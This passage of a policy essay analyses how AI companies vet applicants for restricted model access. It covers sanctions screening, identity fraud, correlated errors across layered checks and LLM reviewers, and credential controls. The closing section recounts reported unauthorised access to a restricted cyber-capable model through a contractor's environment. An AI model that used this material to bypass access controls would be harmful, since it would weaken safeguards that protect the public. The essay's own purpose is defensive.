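| Honest applicants (99,990) | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

The search wrongly flags only about 1% of honest applicants, but that 1% far outnumbers all the bad-faith applicants, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 250 hours to find nine people. Because nearly every flag would be false, they might start clearing them without looking closely.

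Comparing full dates of birth would clear nearly all the false flags caused by similar names, because two strangers rarely share a date of birth. Comparing only birth years would still clear most of them. Some list entries have no date of birth, and the reviewer then needs another fact, such as a birthplace.

Better name matching also helps. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared four families of language models with common matching algorithms on names and addresses. Across realistic thresholds, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives on average than the best conventional algorithm and detected 11% more of the true matches. Smaller models did about as well, which should keep costs down. If an AI company achieved the same reduction, its 1,000 false flags would fall to about 80. Roughly one flag in ten would then be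 correct, so each would still need a review.

Companies have had little public evidence for comparing products. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports finding no earlier public benchmark for matching pairs of sanctions records, partly because the data is usually proprietary. An AI company should therefore test a product on names like those of its own applicants, including names from other alphabets, before relying on a vendor's error rates.

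The example also probably overstates how many bad-faith applicants a search would catch. A search can flag 90% of them only if nearly all are on a list, and most people who want to misuse a model probably aren't. If only two of the ten were listed, a perfect search would find two. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence of an applicant's intentions.

### Marking ordinary people as possible terrorists

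In 2002, the credit agency TransUnion began offering businesses an extra check that compared their customers with OFAC's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals (*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2021). The software compared only first and last names. If both matched, TransUnion placed an alert on the customer's credit report.

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw an alert and refused to sell to him, saying that he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead. The next day, Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file. The copy it sent didn't mention the alert, but TransUnion told him about the possible match in a separate letter.

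Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The parties agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors over about seven months. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue over the inaccurate alerts, and sent the case back to the lower court.

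TransUnion argued that its alerts were not literally false, because they described each person only as a "potential match". The majority replied that calling someone a potential terrorist causes much the same harm as calling them a terrorist.

TransUnion had lost an earlier lawsuit over these alerts. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his dissent that the company then stopped flagging similar names and required an exact match, but still didn't compare birth dates, middle initials or citizenship. Even an exact match can't separate two people with the same name. TransUnion needed a second fact about each person, such as a date of birth, which lenders commonly have for their customers.

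An AI company usually has an applicant's date of birth from identity proofing, so it has no excuse for refusing someone because of a name match alone. It should also avoid telling an applicant's employer about a possible sanctions match before a reviewer has confirmed it.

### Confirming borrowed identities

E-Verify, a US government system, shows how a confirming search can fail. Employers use it to check whether new employees may work in the country. The employer enters the person's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship or immigration status. The system compares these details with Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalised citizens, with Homeland Security records. If everything matches, it confirms that the person may work, usually at once.

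The research firm Westat evaluated the system in 2009 for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs it. USCIS's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* draws on 9.4 million cases from 2004 to 2008, a survey of 2,320 employers and visits to 109. Westat usually couldn't establish whether a particular worker was really authorised, so it estimated the error rates with a statistical model. These are its estimates for April to June 2008, as shares of all cases:

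| | Confirmed at first | Not confirmed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised workers | 93.1% | 0.7% |
| Unauthorised workers | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The initial result was right in about 96% of cases, but most of those cases involved authorised workers. The system wrongly confirmed about 54% of unauthorised workers, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%. Employers submitted about 1.7 million cases in those three months, so the estimate implies roughly 56,000 wrong confirmations.

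Westat attributed these errors mainly to identity fraud. Many unauthorised workers gave the details of a real person who was allowed to work. The system correctly matched those details to government records, but a match does not prove that the details belong to the applicant.

The weakness remained in 2025, when immigration officers raided Glenn Valley Foods, a meatpacking plant in Omaha that used E-Verify. ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, said that about 70 workers had used stolen identities and that the fraud had more than 100 victims. The lawyer Amy Peck argues in *‘Unintended consequence’*, published by Flatwater Free Press, that wider use of E-Verify increases identity theft. Before the system existed, a worker could make up a Social Security number, but now the number has to belong to someone.

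AI companies should expect the same shift. If a company begins to check passport numbers against government records, invented numbers will stop working and stolen ones will become more useful to impostors. Searching a second database for the same stolen details may add little, because the real owner's record is likely to be correct there too. The company has to connect the record to the applicant, by comparing faces or contacting the person through details it found independently. E-Verify introduced a limited form of face comparison in 2007, when it began showing employers the government's stored photograph for some immigration documents. At the time of the evaluation, it had no such photographs for driving licences or US passports.

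E-Verify also wrongly flagged honest people when its records were out of date. Of the workers it eventually confirmed, it had at first failed to confirm 2.6% of those born abroad and 0.1% of those born in the United States. The figure for naturalised citizens was 3.2%, largely because government databases hadn't yet recorded their change of citizenship. Workers had ten federal working days to contact the responsible agency, but some employers never told them about the mismatch. An AI company that finds a discrepancy should tell the applicant which details don't match and let them show a newer document.

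### Sharing lists of banned users

Feldman and colleagues propose a shared exclusion list. When one host of biological tools revokes access because of misuse, it would add the person or institution to the list, which other hosts could consult. Banks already share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing in a similar way.

The case for a shared list of banned users is strong when several companies offer similar capabilities. A person whom Anthropic removes from Red Team Access could apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red, and a shared list would at least prompt OpenAI to ask about the ban.

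The main objection to a shared list of bans is that its entries may be unreliable. A government conviction or sanctions order follows a legal process, whereas a ban may be the decision of one reviewer at one company. Feldman and colleagues count producing outputs that don't fit a declared research purpose as grounds for revoking access, which could apply to a scientist who changed projects without updating a form. They give objective criteria as their reason for using government lists, and a shared list of such bans lacks those criteria.

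Sharing bans also makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose five companies each ban 200 people a year and 5% of the bans are wrong. Without a shared list, 50 honest people each lose access to one company. If every company enforces every entry, they lose access to all five. Some may be victims of identity theft. If an impostor gains access with Ana Costa's stolen passport and the company bans "Ana Costa", all five companies may later reject the real Ana Costa.

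*TransUnion* suggests why sharing a suspicion carries more legal risk than recording it privately. The U.S. Supreme Court compared the alerts that stayed in TransUnion's files, which concerned 6,332 people, to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. TransUnion had sent businesses alerts about the other 1,853 people, and the Court compared the harm to them with defamation. The ruling decided who could sue a credit agency in federal court, so it doesn't settle whether an AI company would be liable for sharing a ban. But a company that wrongly told its competitors that a scientist had tried to make a weapon would cause similar harm.

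European data protection law generally requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and gives people rights to see and correct it. Competition authorities may object if rivals agree not to serve someone, but that risk is probably lower if companies share facts and each decides for itself. US law protects banks that share information under set conditions, and AI companies would have good reason to seek similar protection before they start sharing.

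Feldman and colleagues want a human to review any decision to revoke access, but leave appeals to each host. That isn't enough for a shared list, because a person who wins an appeal at one company could remain on copies held by the others. A fair list would need some common rules:

- The company that bans someone records what happened and what evidence it has. It shares only confirmed, serious misuse, not a failed identity check or an unusual request.
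- Each entry includes a birth date and a document number as well as a name, and shows whether the identity may have been stolen.
- An entry expires after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the company reviews the evidence and renews it.
- The banned person learns who made the entry and why, unless this would endanger an investigation, and can appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Any correction goes to every company that received the entry.
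- A company that finds an applicant on the list reviews the case itself before refusing.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and to show people their files on request. Even if the act doesn't cover a list of banned AI users, these duties would be a sensible minimum for whoever keeps one.

A list limited to confirmed misuse will miss some dangerous people, including anyone who raises a little suspicion at several companies but never enough for a ban. Sharing suspicions would catch more of them but would also list many more honest researchers. It seems better to begin with a short list for the most dangerous tiers of access, where there are few applicants and a reviewer has time to call the company that made the entry.

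## How shared errors weaken layered checks

An AI company rarely relies on a single check. It may inspect a passport, confirm an address and look up an employer, hoping that a bad-faith applicant who gets past one check will fail another. If each of three checks passes 10% of bad-faith applicants and the checks' errors are independent, all three together will pass 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Shared errors can make that rate higher.

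That answer is right only if the checks are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change a bad-faith applicant's chance of passing another. Real checks often rely on the same records or fail on the same people. The share of bad-faith applicants who get through can then be 20 or even 50 times higher, even though each check looks just as good when the company tests it alone.

### Two checks that tend to agree

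Call the share of bad-faith applicants who pass each check p. If two checks are independent, p² pass both. Correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far the real share exceeds that:

ρ = (share who pass both − p²) ÷ (p − p²)

The divisor is the largest possible excess, which occurs when exactly the same people pass both checks. So ρ is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always agree. Since p − p² equals p(1 − p), rearranging gives:

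share who pass both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the share of bad-faith applicants who pass both checks is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. If the checks' errors were independent, it would be 1%.

| Correlation | Pass both checks | Share of those who passed one check that the other stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
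| 1 | 10% | None |

The correlation between pairs of checks doesn't determine how many people pass all three. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the share who pass all three could be anything from zero to 3.7%, depending on how often people who pass two checks also pass the third. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, similarly doubted that a single correlation figure could describe how several programs fail together. A company therefore needs to know why its checks fail together, which may be because several trust the same false record or because some applicants are hard for any check to catch.

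### One false record behind three checks

A common-cause error is one fault that makes several checks fail together. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 bad-faith applicants, 200 (2%) hold a false record, such as a register entry in an invented name. Three checks all rely on this record, so they all pass these 200 people. Each check passes 1,000 applicants in total, so it also passes 800 of the other 9,800 (about 8.2%), through errors assumed to be unrelated between checks.

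| Checks | Get through with the false record | Get through without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks that trust the record | 200 | 5 | 205 (2.05%) |
| The same three, plus a fourth that trusts it | 200 | Fewer than 1 | 200 (2.00%) |
| Two that trust it, plus a weaker one that uses separate data | 40 | 13 | 53 (0.53%) |

Three independent checks would have let through ten people. With a shared false record, at least 200 people get through, however many times the company consults that record. Better matching software won't help, because the applicant's details match the record.

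The check in the last row passes 20% of bad-faith applicants, twice the share passed by the check it replaces. It still cuts the total by almost three-quarters, because it can catch some of the 200. It would do as well as the old third check even if it passed 77% of bad-faith applicants. A phone call to a former client may therefore be more useful than another expensive database search.

The three original checks together let through 20 times as many people as three independent checks would. A company could easily overlook this problem because the correlation between any two of the checks is only about 0.18, which looks harmless.

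### Applicants who are hard for every check

Checks that share no data can also fail together. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for critical software, which engineers hoped to make more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even programmers who never meet will tend to fail on the same ones.

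The same mathematics applies to applicants. Each bad-faith applicant has their own chance, θ (theta), of passing a given kind of check. The share who pass one check is the average of θ. If the checks make separate errors on any given person, the share who pass two is the average of θ². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, which measures how much θ differs from person to person:

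share who pass both = p² + variance of θ

The checks are independent only if the variance is zero, so that every bad-faith applicant is equally hard to catch.

In another invented example, 90% of bad-faith applicants are clumsy and pass each check with probability 0.02, while 10% are skilled and pass with probability 0.82. The share who pass any one check is still 10%, since 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.1. The share who pass three checks is 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ = 0.055, or 5.5%, and nearly all of them are skilled. Adding checks lowers this share slowly, because each one stops only 18% of the skilled applicants who remain. A fourth check would lower it to 4.5%, and ten checks would lower it to 1.4%.

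Bad-faith applicants who use their own names are an extreme case of shared error, because they pass identity checks almost every time. If they make up 30% of all bad-faith applicants, a company will still let about that share through no matter how many passport, face and address checks it adds. It can catch them only by examining something other than identity, such as their purpose.

The best remedy is to combine checks that are difficult for different people to pass. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. They showed that using different methods reduces joint failures and in theory could make them rarer than if the programs failed independently.

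Suppose half of all bad-faith applicants are good forgers with no scientific training, and half are trained scientists who forge badly. The forgers pass a document check 18% of the time and a technical interview 2% of the time, and these rates are reversed for the scientists. Each check passes 10% of bad-faith applicants, but only 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36% pass both, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. A well-funded group could employ both a forger and a scientist, so this combination works best against people who act alone.

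### Why a copied record adds no evidence

A reviewer who finds an applicant in two databases may feel much more confident than after finding them in one. Bayes' rule gives how much confidence each match justifies. The reviewer multiplies the odds that the applicant is acting in bad faith by the chance that a bad-faith applicant would produce this match, divided by the chance that an honest one would.

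In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 20 mean harm, so the odds that an applicant means harm are 1 to 49. A database check passes 10% of those 20 and 98% of the honest applicants, which leaves 2 who mean harm and about 960 who are honest. The odds fall to 1 to 480. If a second, independent database has the same error rates, a match there too lowers the odds to about 1 to 4,700.

Suppose that the second database copied its entries from the first. Everyone who matched the first will also match the second, whether honest or not. Both chances in the ratio are therefore 1, and the second match leaves the odds at 1 to 480.

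Most pairs of databases lie between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.3, the second database would pass 37% of the bad-faith applicants who passed the first. If it still passed 98% of the honest ones, the odds would fall to about 1 to 1,270. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the reviewer would expect from independent databases.

A disagreement between copies can still be informative. If a company registry lists one director and a business directory that copies it lists another, the firm may have changed directors since the directory's last update, which gives the reviewer a reason to ask when and why.

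### Programs that fail together

Software allows a direct test of independence, because researchers can run many programs on the same million inputs and count the failures. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

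Six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests, eight programs failed together.

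Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to several students misunderstanding the same mathematics, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, but because computers round their results, comparing cosines can give wrong answers in borderline cases. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

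Human reviewers could also share errors. Two reviewers at different companies who never speak to each other may still find the same false story convincing if they have similar training.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical error, including some written in different languages by different companies' agents.

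Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Voting removes mistakes that only one of the three programs makes, so the mistakes that at least two share set a minimum number of failures, much like the 200 applicants with a false record.

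The exact numbers don't carry over to access checks, because a voting system fails when two of three programs are wrong, whereas a bad-faith applicant usually has to get past every check. The pattern seems general, though. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, concludes that using different versions improves reliability to some extent, but that engineers can't assume the versions fail independently and find it hard to assess how much dependence remains. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues) applies a related model to methods of finding software faults, which are more like applicant checks because each tries to catch problems that another may have missed. The benefit of combining these methods again depends on both how good each one is and how far they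 depend on each other.

Improving checks can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. Similarly, if an AI company tunes all its checks on the same collection of past frauds, each check will get better at spotting those frauds, but all of them may miss the same new one.

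Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. AI companies have an easier task, because they are trying to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 2% or 5%, and covert tests can help them estimate the correlation between failures.

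### Identities that create their own evidence

Credit records are a clear example of shared false data. A synthetic identity is an invented person, often built from a mixture of real and made-up details. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains how the credit system can make one look real. When a lender asks a credit bureau about an applicant the bureau has no record of, the bureau automatically creates a file, even if the lender rejects the application. The file then appears to prove that the person exists.

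If the information in a credit file came from the applicant, a match with that file is the applicant's own attestation. An AI company might find the applicant's name in the file, buy an address confirmation from a service that consults the same file, and accept a bank account that the file helped the applicant open. The company would count three successful checks, but all three would rely on a form the applicant had filled in.

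The Federal Reserve cites an estimate by the firm ID Analytics that traditional fraud models fail to flag 85–95% of applicants who are probably synthetic. The figure is rough because the industry doesn't agree on what counts as a synthetic identity. Synthetic identities are hard to detect because they often include the Social Security number of a child, an elderly person or someone who is homeless, and these people seldom look at their credit records. An ordinary adult whose identity is stolen usually notices and complains.

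A long repayment history is better evidence than a credit file alone, but it isn't conclusive, since some fraudsters maintain synthetic identities for years. A stronger check is to consult the Social Security Administration, which issues the numbers. Since 2008, it has let paying subscribers check whether a name and date of birth match a number, with the holder's written consent. An invented name attached to a child's number should fail this check, however convincing the credit file looks.

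In October 2019, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that banks had trouble detecting synthetic identities despite their know-your-customer checks. It later recommended a layered approach that combines manual review with automated analysis. This is sound advice if the reviewer checks evidence the software didn't use, such as the issuer's records. A reviewer who reads the same credit file the software scored will probably reach the same conclusion.

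### Questions drawn from stolen files

Many US government agencies used to verify people online by asking questions that only the right person should be able to answer. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how this worked. A credit agency generated multiple-choice questions from the person's credit file, such as who their mortgage lender was or where they used to live. If the person answered enough correctly, the government agency accepted the identity.

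In 2017, Equifax, one of the three national credit agencies, announced a breach that had exposed the personal data of at least 145.5 million people in the United States. The attackers obtained names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and some driving licence numbers. Anyone with a person's data could fill in an application correctly in that person's name, and might also answer some of the verification questions about them.

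The breach weakened checks at many organisations at once. Even officials at agencies that bought nothing from Equifax were worried, because a person's previous addresses are the same whoever asks about them. Buying identity-check questions from a different credit agency would therefore have helped little.

In 2017, NIST effectively barred federal agencies from using such questions for sensitive services. It also pointed out that honest people often forget the answers. But when GAO reviewed six agencies in 2019, only two had stopped using the questions. The agency that runs Medicare objected that the alternatives weren't feasible for the people it served. GAO has since closed all its recommendations as implemented, although several agencies had only made a plan to stop.

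The tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), was one of the two agencies that had stopped. It began sending a code to the applicant's phone and asked a credit agency to confirm, using phone company records, that the number belonged to the applicant. The IRS kept the same kind of supplier but got its evidence from a different source. A company can also change suppliers and still get its evidence from the same source, if the new supplier consults the old one's data.

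### When language models review applications

AI companies could use language models to read applications, and might have several models vote on each one. Recent measurements suggest that these votes would not be independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one dataset of exam questions with three wrong options each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using the best model from each developer may not add much variety.

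A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best one answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it.

How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. In the pair with the most shared errors, both models gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of the cases where at least one was wrong. In the pair with the fewest, the figure was 2.1%.

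All three studies used questions with a known right answer, whereas an application may contain nothing obviously wrong, so the shared error rate in application reviews could be higher or lower than in the studies. Before deciding which models to combine, a company should measure that rate on applications whose outcome it already knows.

An AI company should also be wary of using its own model to review applications. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model gives too much credit to wrong answers it would have given itself, especially if both come from the same company. Applicants have probably used the company's chatbot before, and may well have used it to write their applications. If the reviewing model is closely related to that chatbot, it may fail to flag the weak points that the chatbot left in.

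For these reasons, a majority vote is a poor rule for granting access. It is safer to send an application to a human reviewer if any model flags it, though this creates more work for reviewers. If three models each wrongly flag 5% of honest applications, and their errors are independent, about 14% of those applications will need human review. When the models share more errors, reviewers have fewer applications to check, but a model is also less likely to catch a problem that the others missed.

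### Several companies with one identity vendor

Because Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, a forged document that gets past Persona's software at one company is more likely to get past it at the other. An applicant's existing approval from OpenAI would therefore give Anthropic little new evidence of identity.

Sharing a vendor doesn't always help impostors, though. Suppose document software passes 10% of forgeries, and compare two extreme cases:

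| | One vendor, identical errors | Two vendors, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries that pass at both companies | 10% | 1% |
| Forgeries that pass at one company or more | 10% | 19% |

An attacker who can use either company's model has a better chance of getting access if the companies use different verification vendors. Separate vendors offer more protection when the attacker needs both models. Since the strongest models have similar abilities, attackers who need only one are probably more common, and on this measure a shared vendor does no harm.

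The greater danger is that one failure affects every company that uses the vendor at once. A faulty software update could let in impostors or lock out honest applicants at all of them, and a data breach could expose documents from all of them. With separate vendors, the same number of faults might occur over the years, but each would affect fewer companies, and one company could warn the others.

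Checks run by a single company can also share a weakness. Persona's document check, face comparison and liveness test all depend on pictures from the applicant's phone. If someone replaces the camera feed with generated images, an attack NIST warns about, all three receive false data. Appeals may have the same weakness. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform to review an appeal. A reviewer who sees only those pictures can correct a software mistake but can't detect that the pictures were false. For the most dangerous tiers, the reviewer should have some evidence that didn't come through the phone, such as confirmation from the document's issuer.

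### Honest people whom every check refuses

When checks share errors, they wrongly reject fewer honest applicants. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 2% of them, about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³) fail at least one. If all three checks reject the same honest applicants, 2% fail. Making checks more independent therefore stops more bad-faith applicants but also rejects more honest ones.

The overlapping checks reject fewer honest applicants on average, but they reject the same people every time. Of 100,000 honest applicants, 2,000 would fail all three checks. A woman who has just changed her name, for instance, may find that her bank, credit file and phone company all still use the old one, so she can't make up for failing one check by passing another. If other AI companies consult the same records, they will turn her away too.

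Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect in hiring. They simulated 20 employers that each used a language model to rank applicants' CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had chosen interviewees at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but even with many different models in use, applicants had far fewer than 20 separate chances.

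An alternative route helps only if it avoids the record that caused the rejection. If the woman with the new name submitted another document from her bank, it would probably be rejected too, whereas a marriage certificate would explain why her names differ. If such a route cleared 80% of the 2,000 people, 400 would still be excluded.

A company could also let applicants pass any two of three independent checks. With the same error rates as before, this would wrongly reject only about 0.1% of honest applicants, down from 5.9%, but it would accept 2.8% of bad-faith applicants, up from 0.1%. That could be reasonable for a tier like Defense Access, but it seems too lenient for tools that can attack networks. In either case, the two successful checks should come from different sources, because otherwise one false record would be enough to gain access.

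### Tracing each check to its source

A company can estimate how much protection its checks really provide in four steps:

1. Trace each check to its original source. The company asks who first recorded the fact and how they knew it, and continues past any vendors or databases that merely passed it on.
2. Group the checks that share a source. Two checks belong together if one lie, one dishonest person, one breach or one technical fault could make both fail.
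3. Count each group once, using the pass rate of its strictest check.
4. If the result isn't good enough, add a check from a source that isn't yet on the list.

Here is how this might work for a small security firm that wants Red Team Access. The pass rates are invented and show the share of bad-faith applicants who would pass each check.

| Check | Pass rate | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a photo of the applicant's licence | 20% | Pictures from the applicant's phone |
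| Compare a selfie with the licence | 10% | Pictures from the applicant's phone |
| Find the name in a credit file | 40% | The applicant's forms to lenders |
| Confirm the address with an identity service that uses the same file | 50% | The applicant's forms to lenders |
| Look up the firm in the company registry | 50% | The firm |
| Find the firm in a business directory | 60% | The firm |
| Read the firm's website | 90% | The firm |
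| Call a past client | 20% | The client |

Multiplying all eight rates gives about 0.02%, or one bad-faith applicant in 5,000. But the eight checks rely on only four sources. Taking the strictest check from each source gives 10% × 40% × 50% × 20% = 0.4%, or one in 250.

The grouping depends on how each check is done. If the AI company calls the client on a number that the firm supplied, an accomplice could answer, so the call belongs in the firm's group and the estimate doubles to 0.8%. Looking up the client's number independently takes a few minutes and keeps the call in a separate group. A university's biosafety officer and the applicant's colleague may also belong in one group, because a front institution could supply both. A public funder's grant record would count separately.

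Even 0.4% is probably too optimistic, because a skilled applicant may do well in all the groups even though they share no data. The only certain upper limit is the pass rate of the strictest single check, here 10%. The estimate is therefore a range from about 0.4% to 10%, and a company that needs a narrower range has to test the checks together.

The table also helps the company choose the next check. A second business directory would leave the estimate at 0.4%, because it repeats what the firm has said about itself. Asking a professional body to confirm the testers' certificates would add a new source. If 30% of bad-faith applicants passed that check, the estimate would fall to 0.12%. The company should repeat the exercise whenever a vendor changes its data supplier, since two groups may then become one.

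Most of these checks offer little protection against people who apply under their own names. For these applicants, the most useful additional evidence may be how they use the model, which the company can see only after approval.

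## Controlling access after approval

A company approves a person or an organisation, but the requests that reach its model come from accounts and software. Suppose Ana Costa passes every check. Her approval protects against misuse only while she controls the account. A thief could take her password, a colleague could borrow her laptop, or her firm could build the model into a product that strangers use. None of these people would have passed a check, and the company's file on Costa would show no problem.

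Costa logs in to an account and creates an access key, a long password for software. A program then uses the key to send requests to the model, often while she is doing something else. Anyone with a copy of the key can send requests in her name. In a large firm, an administrator also chooses which staff share the approval, so the AI company depends on the judgement of someone it may never have met.

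### Controls on accounts and keys

Both companies now attach conditions to approval, and each condition addresses a different way for access to reach the wrong person.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Current condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware passkey | Someone steals the password | OpenAI requires one for individuals in Daybreak |
| Short-lived credentials | A copied key works for months | Anthropic requires Defense Access keys to expire within seven days |
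| Seat limits | One approval spreads through a whole company | Anthropic caps its two upper tiers at 75 and 25 people |
| Named workspaces | Other staff or customers pick up the access | Both companies exclude the default workspace or project |
| Approved network addresses | A thief uses a stolen key from elsewhere | OpenAI requires them for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Ban on resale | A customer passes access on to strangers | OpenAI forbids resale and any other onward access |
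| Separate approval for serving customers | A legitimate product helps people nobody has checked | Anthropic reviews each service or product |

A passkey replaces the password with a secret number stored on a device. The device proves that it holds the secret without revealing it, and only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. OpenAI wants the secret on a physical key that nobody can copy, so a passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to comply, although Biometric Update had reported a start date of 1 September.

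An attacker who can't steal a user's security key might pose as the user and claim to have lost it. OpenAI's recovery rules make this hard. The user needs another registered key or a saved recovery key, and recovery takes at least 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice. Support staff can't bypass the process, so an honest user who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

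Anthropic requires login methods that resist phishing through fake websites for Red Team and Specialized Access, and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. From that date, Defense Access customers will also be barred from using access keys. Anthropic recommends that the customer's software instead prove its identity and receive a temporary credential. Until the ban takes effect, someone who copies a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. Anthropic's terms for the upper tiers are inconsistent because applicants attest that they replace keys every seven days, but the settings in its developer console require them to turn keys off.

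In those tiers, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the seat limit, even those who never use the model. If the organisation goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. A company with 80 administrators therefore couldn't use Red Team Access in the console without reducing their number. Counting administrators makes sense because they can grant access, though the rule seems harsh.

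Named workspaces keep restricted capabilities separate from ordinary work. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off after approval. An administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects, and someone then has to turn it on for each request. Anthropic's Enterprise and developer customers can also limit Defense Access to chosen staff, but on Team plans it covers every user.

A firm that wants to use a model to serve its own customers faces another review. Anthropic accepts applications for services run by the firm's staff and now also for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Data retention must be on, and a company officer must sign off. OpenAI bars customer-facing use of Daybreak and refers firms that want this to a separate partner programme.

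Some of these conditions are more reliable than others. The AI company's own systems can enforce an expiry date, a seat count or a list of network addresses, but Anthropic relies on the customer's attestation for background checks and control of testers' devices.

### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person.

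Anthropic confirmed only part of this. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment (computer systems run by an outside supplier). It said it had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond that environment.

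The other details come from press reports. The Next Web says that someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped, and that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) adds that the group reportedly didn't use the model for cybersecurity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so the access lasted at least two weeks. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had ended the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

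Better identity checks on applicants would not have stopped this group, because its members never applied. So an AI company has to hold its vendors to the same rules as its customers, including named users, expiring credentials and logs the company can read. It also needs to detect misuse itself. Anthropic's statement does not make clear whether its own monitoring had detected the group before a journalist asked about it.

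David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each person had a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 86% among 2,000 people and about 7% among 75. A limit of 75 seats therefore greatly reduces the risk at one organisation, but 30 organisations with 75 seats each would bring the programme back above 2,000 people.

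### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

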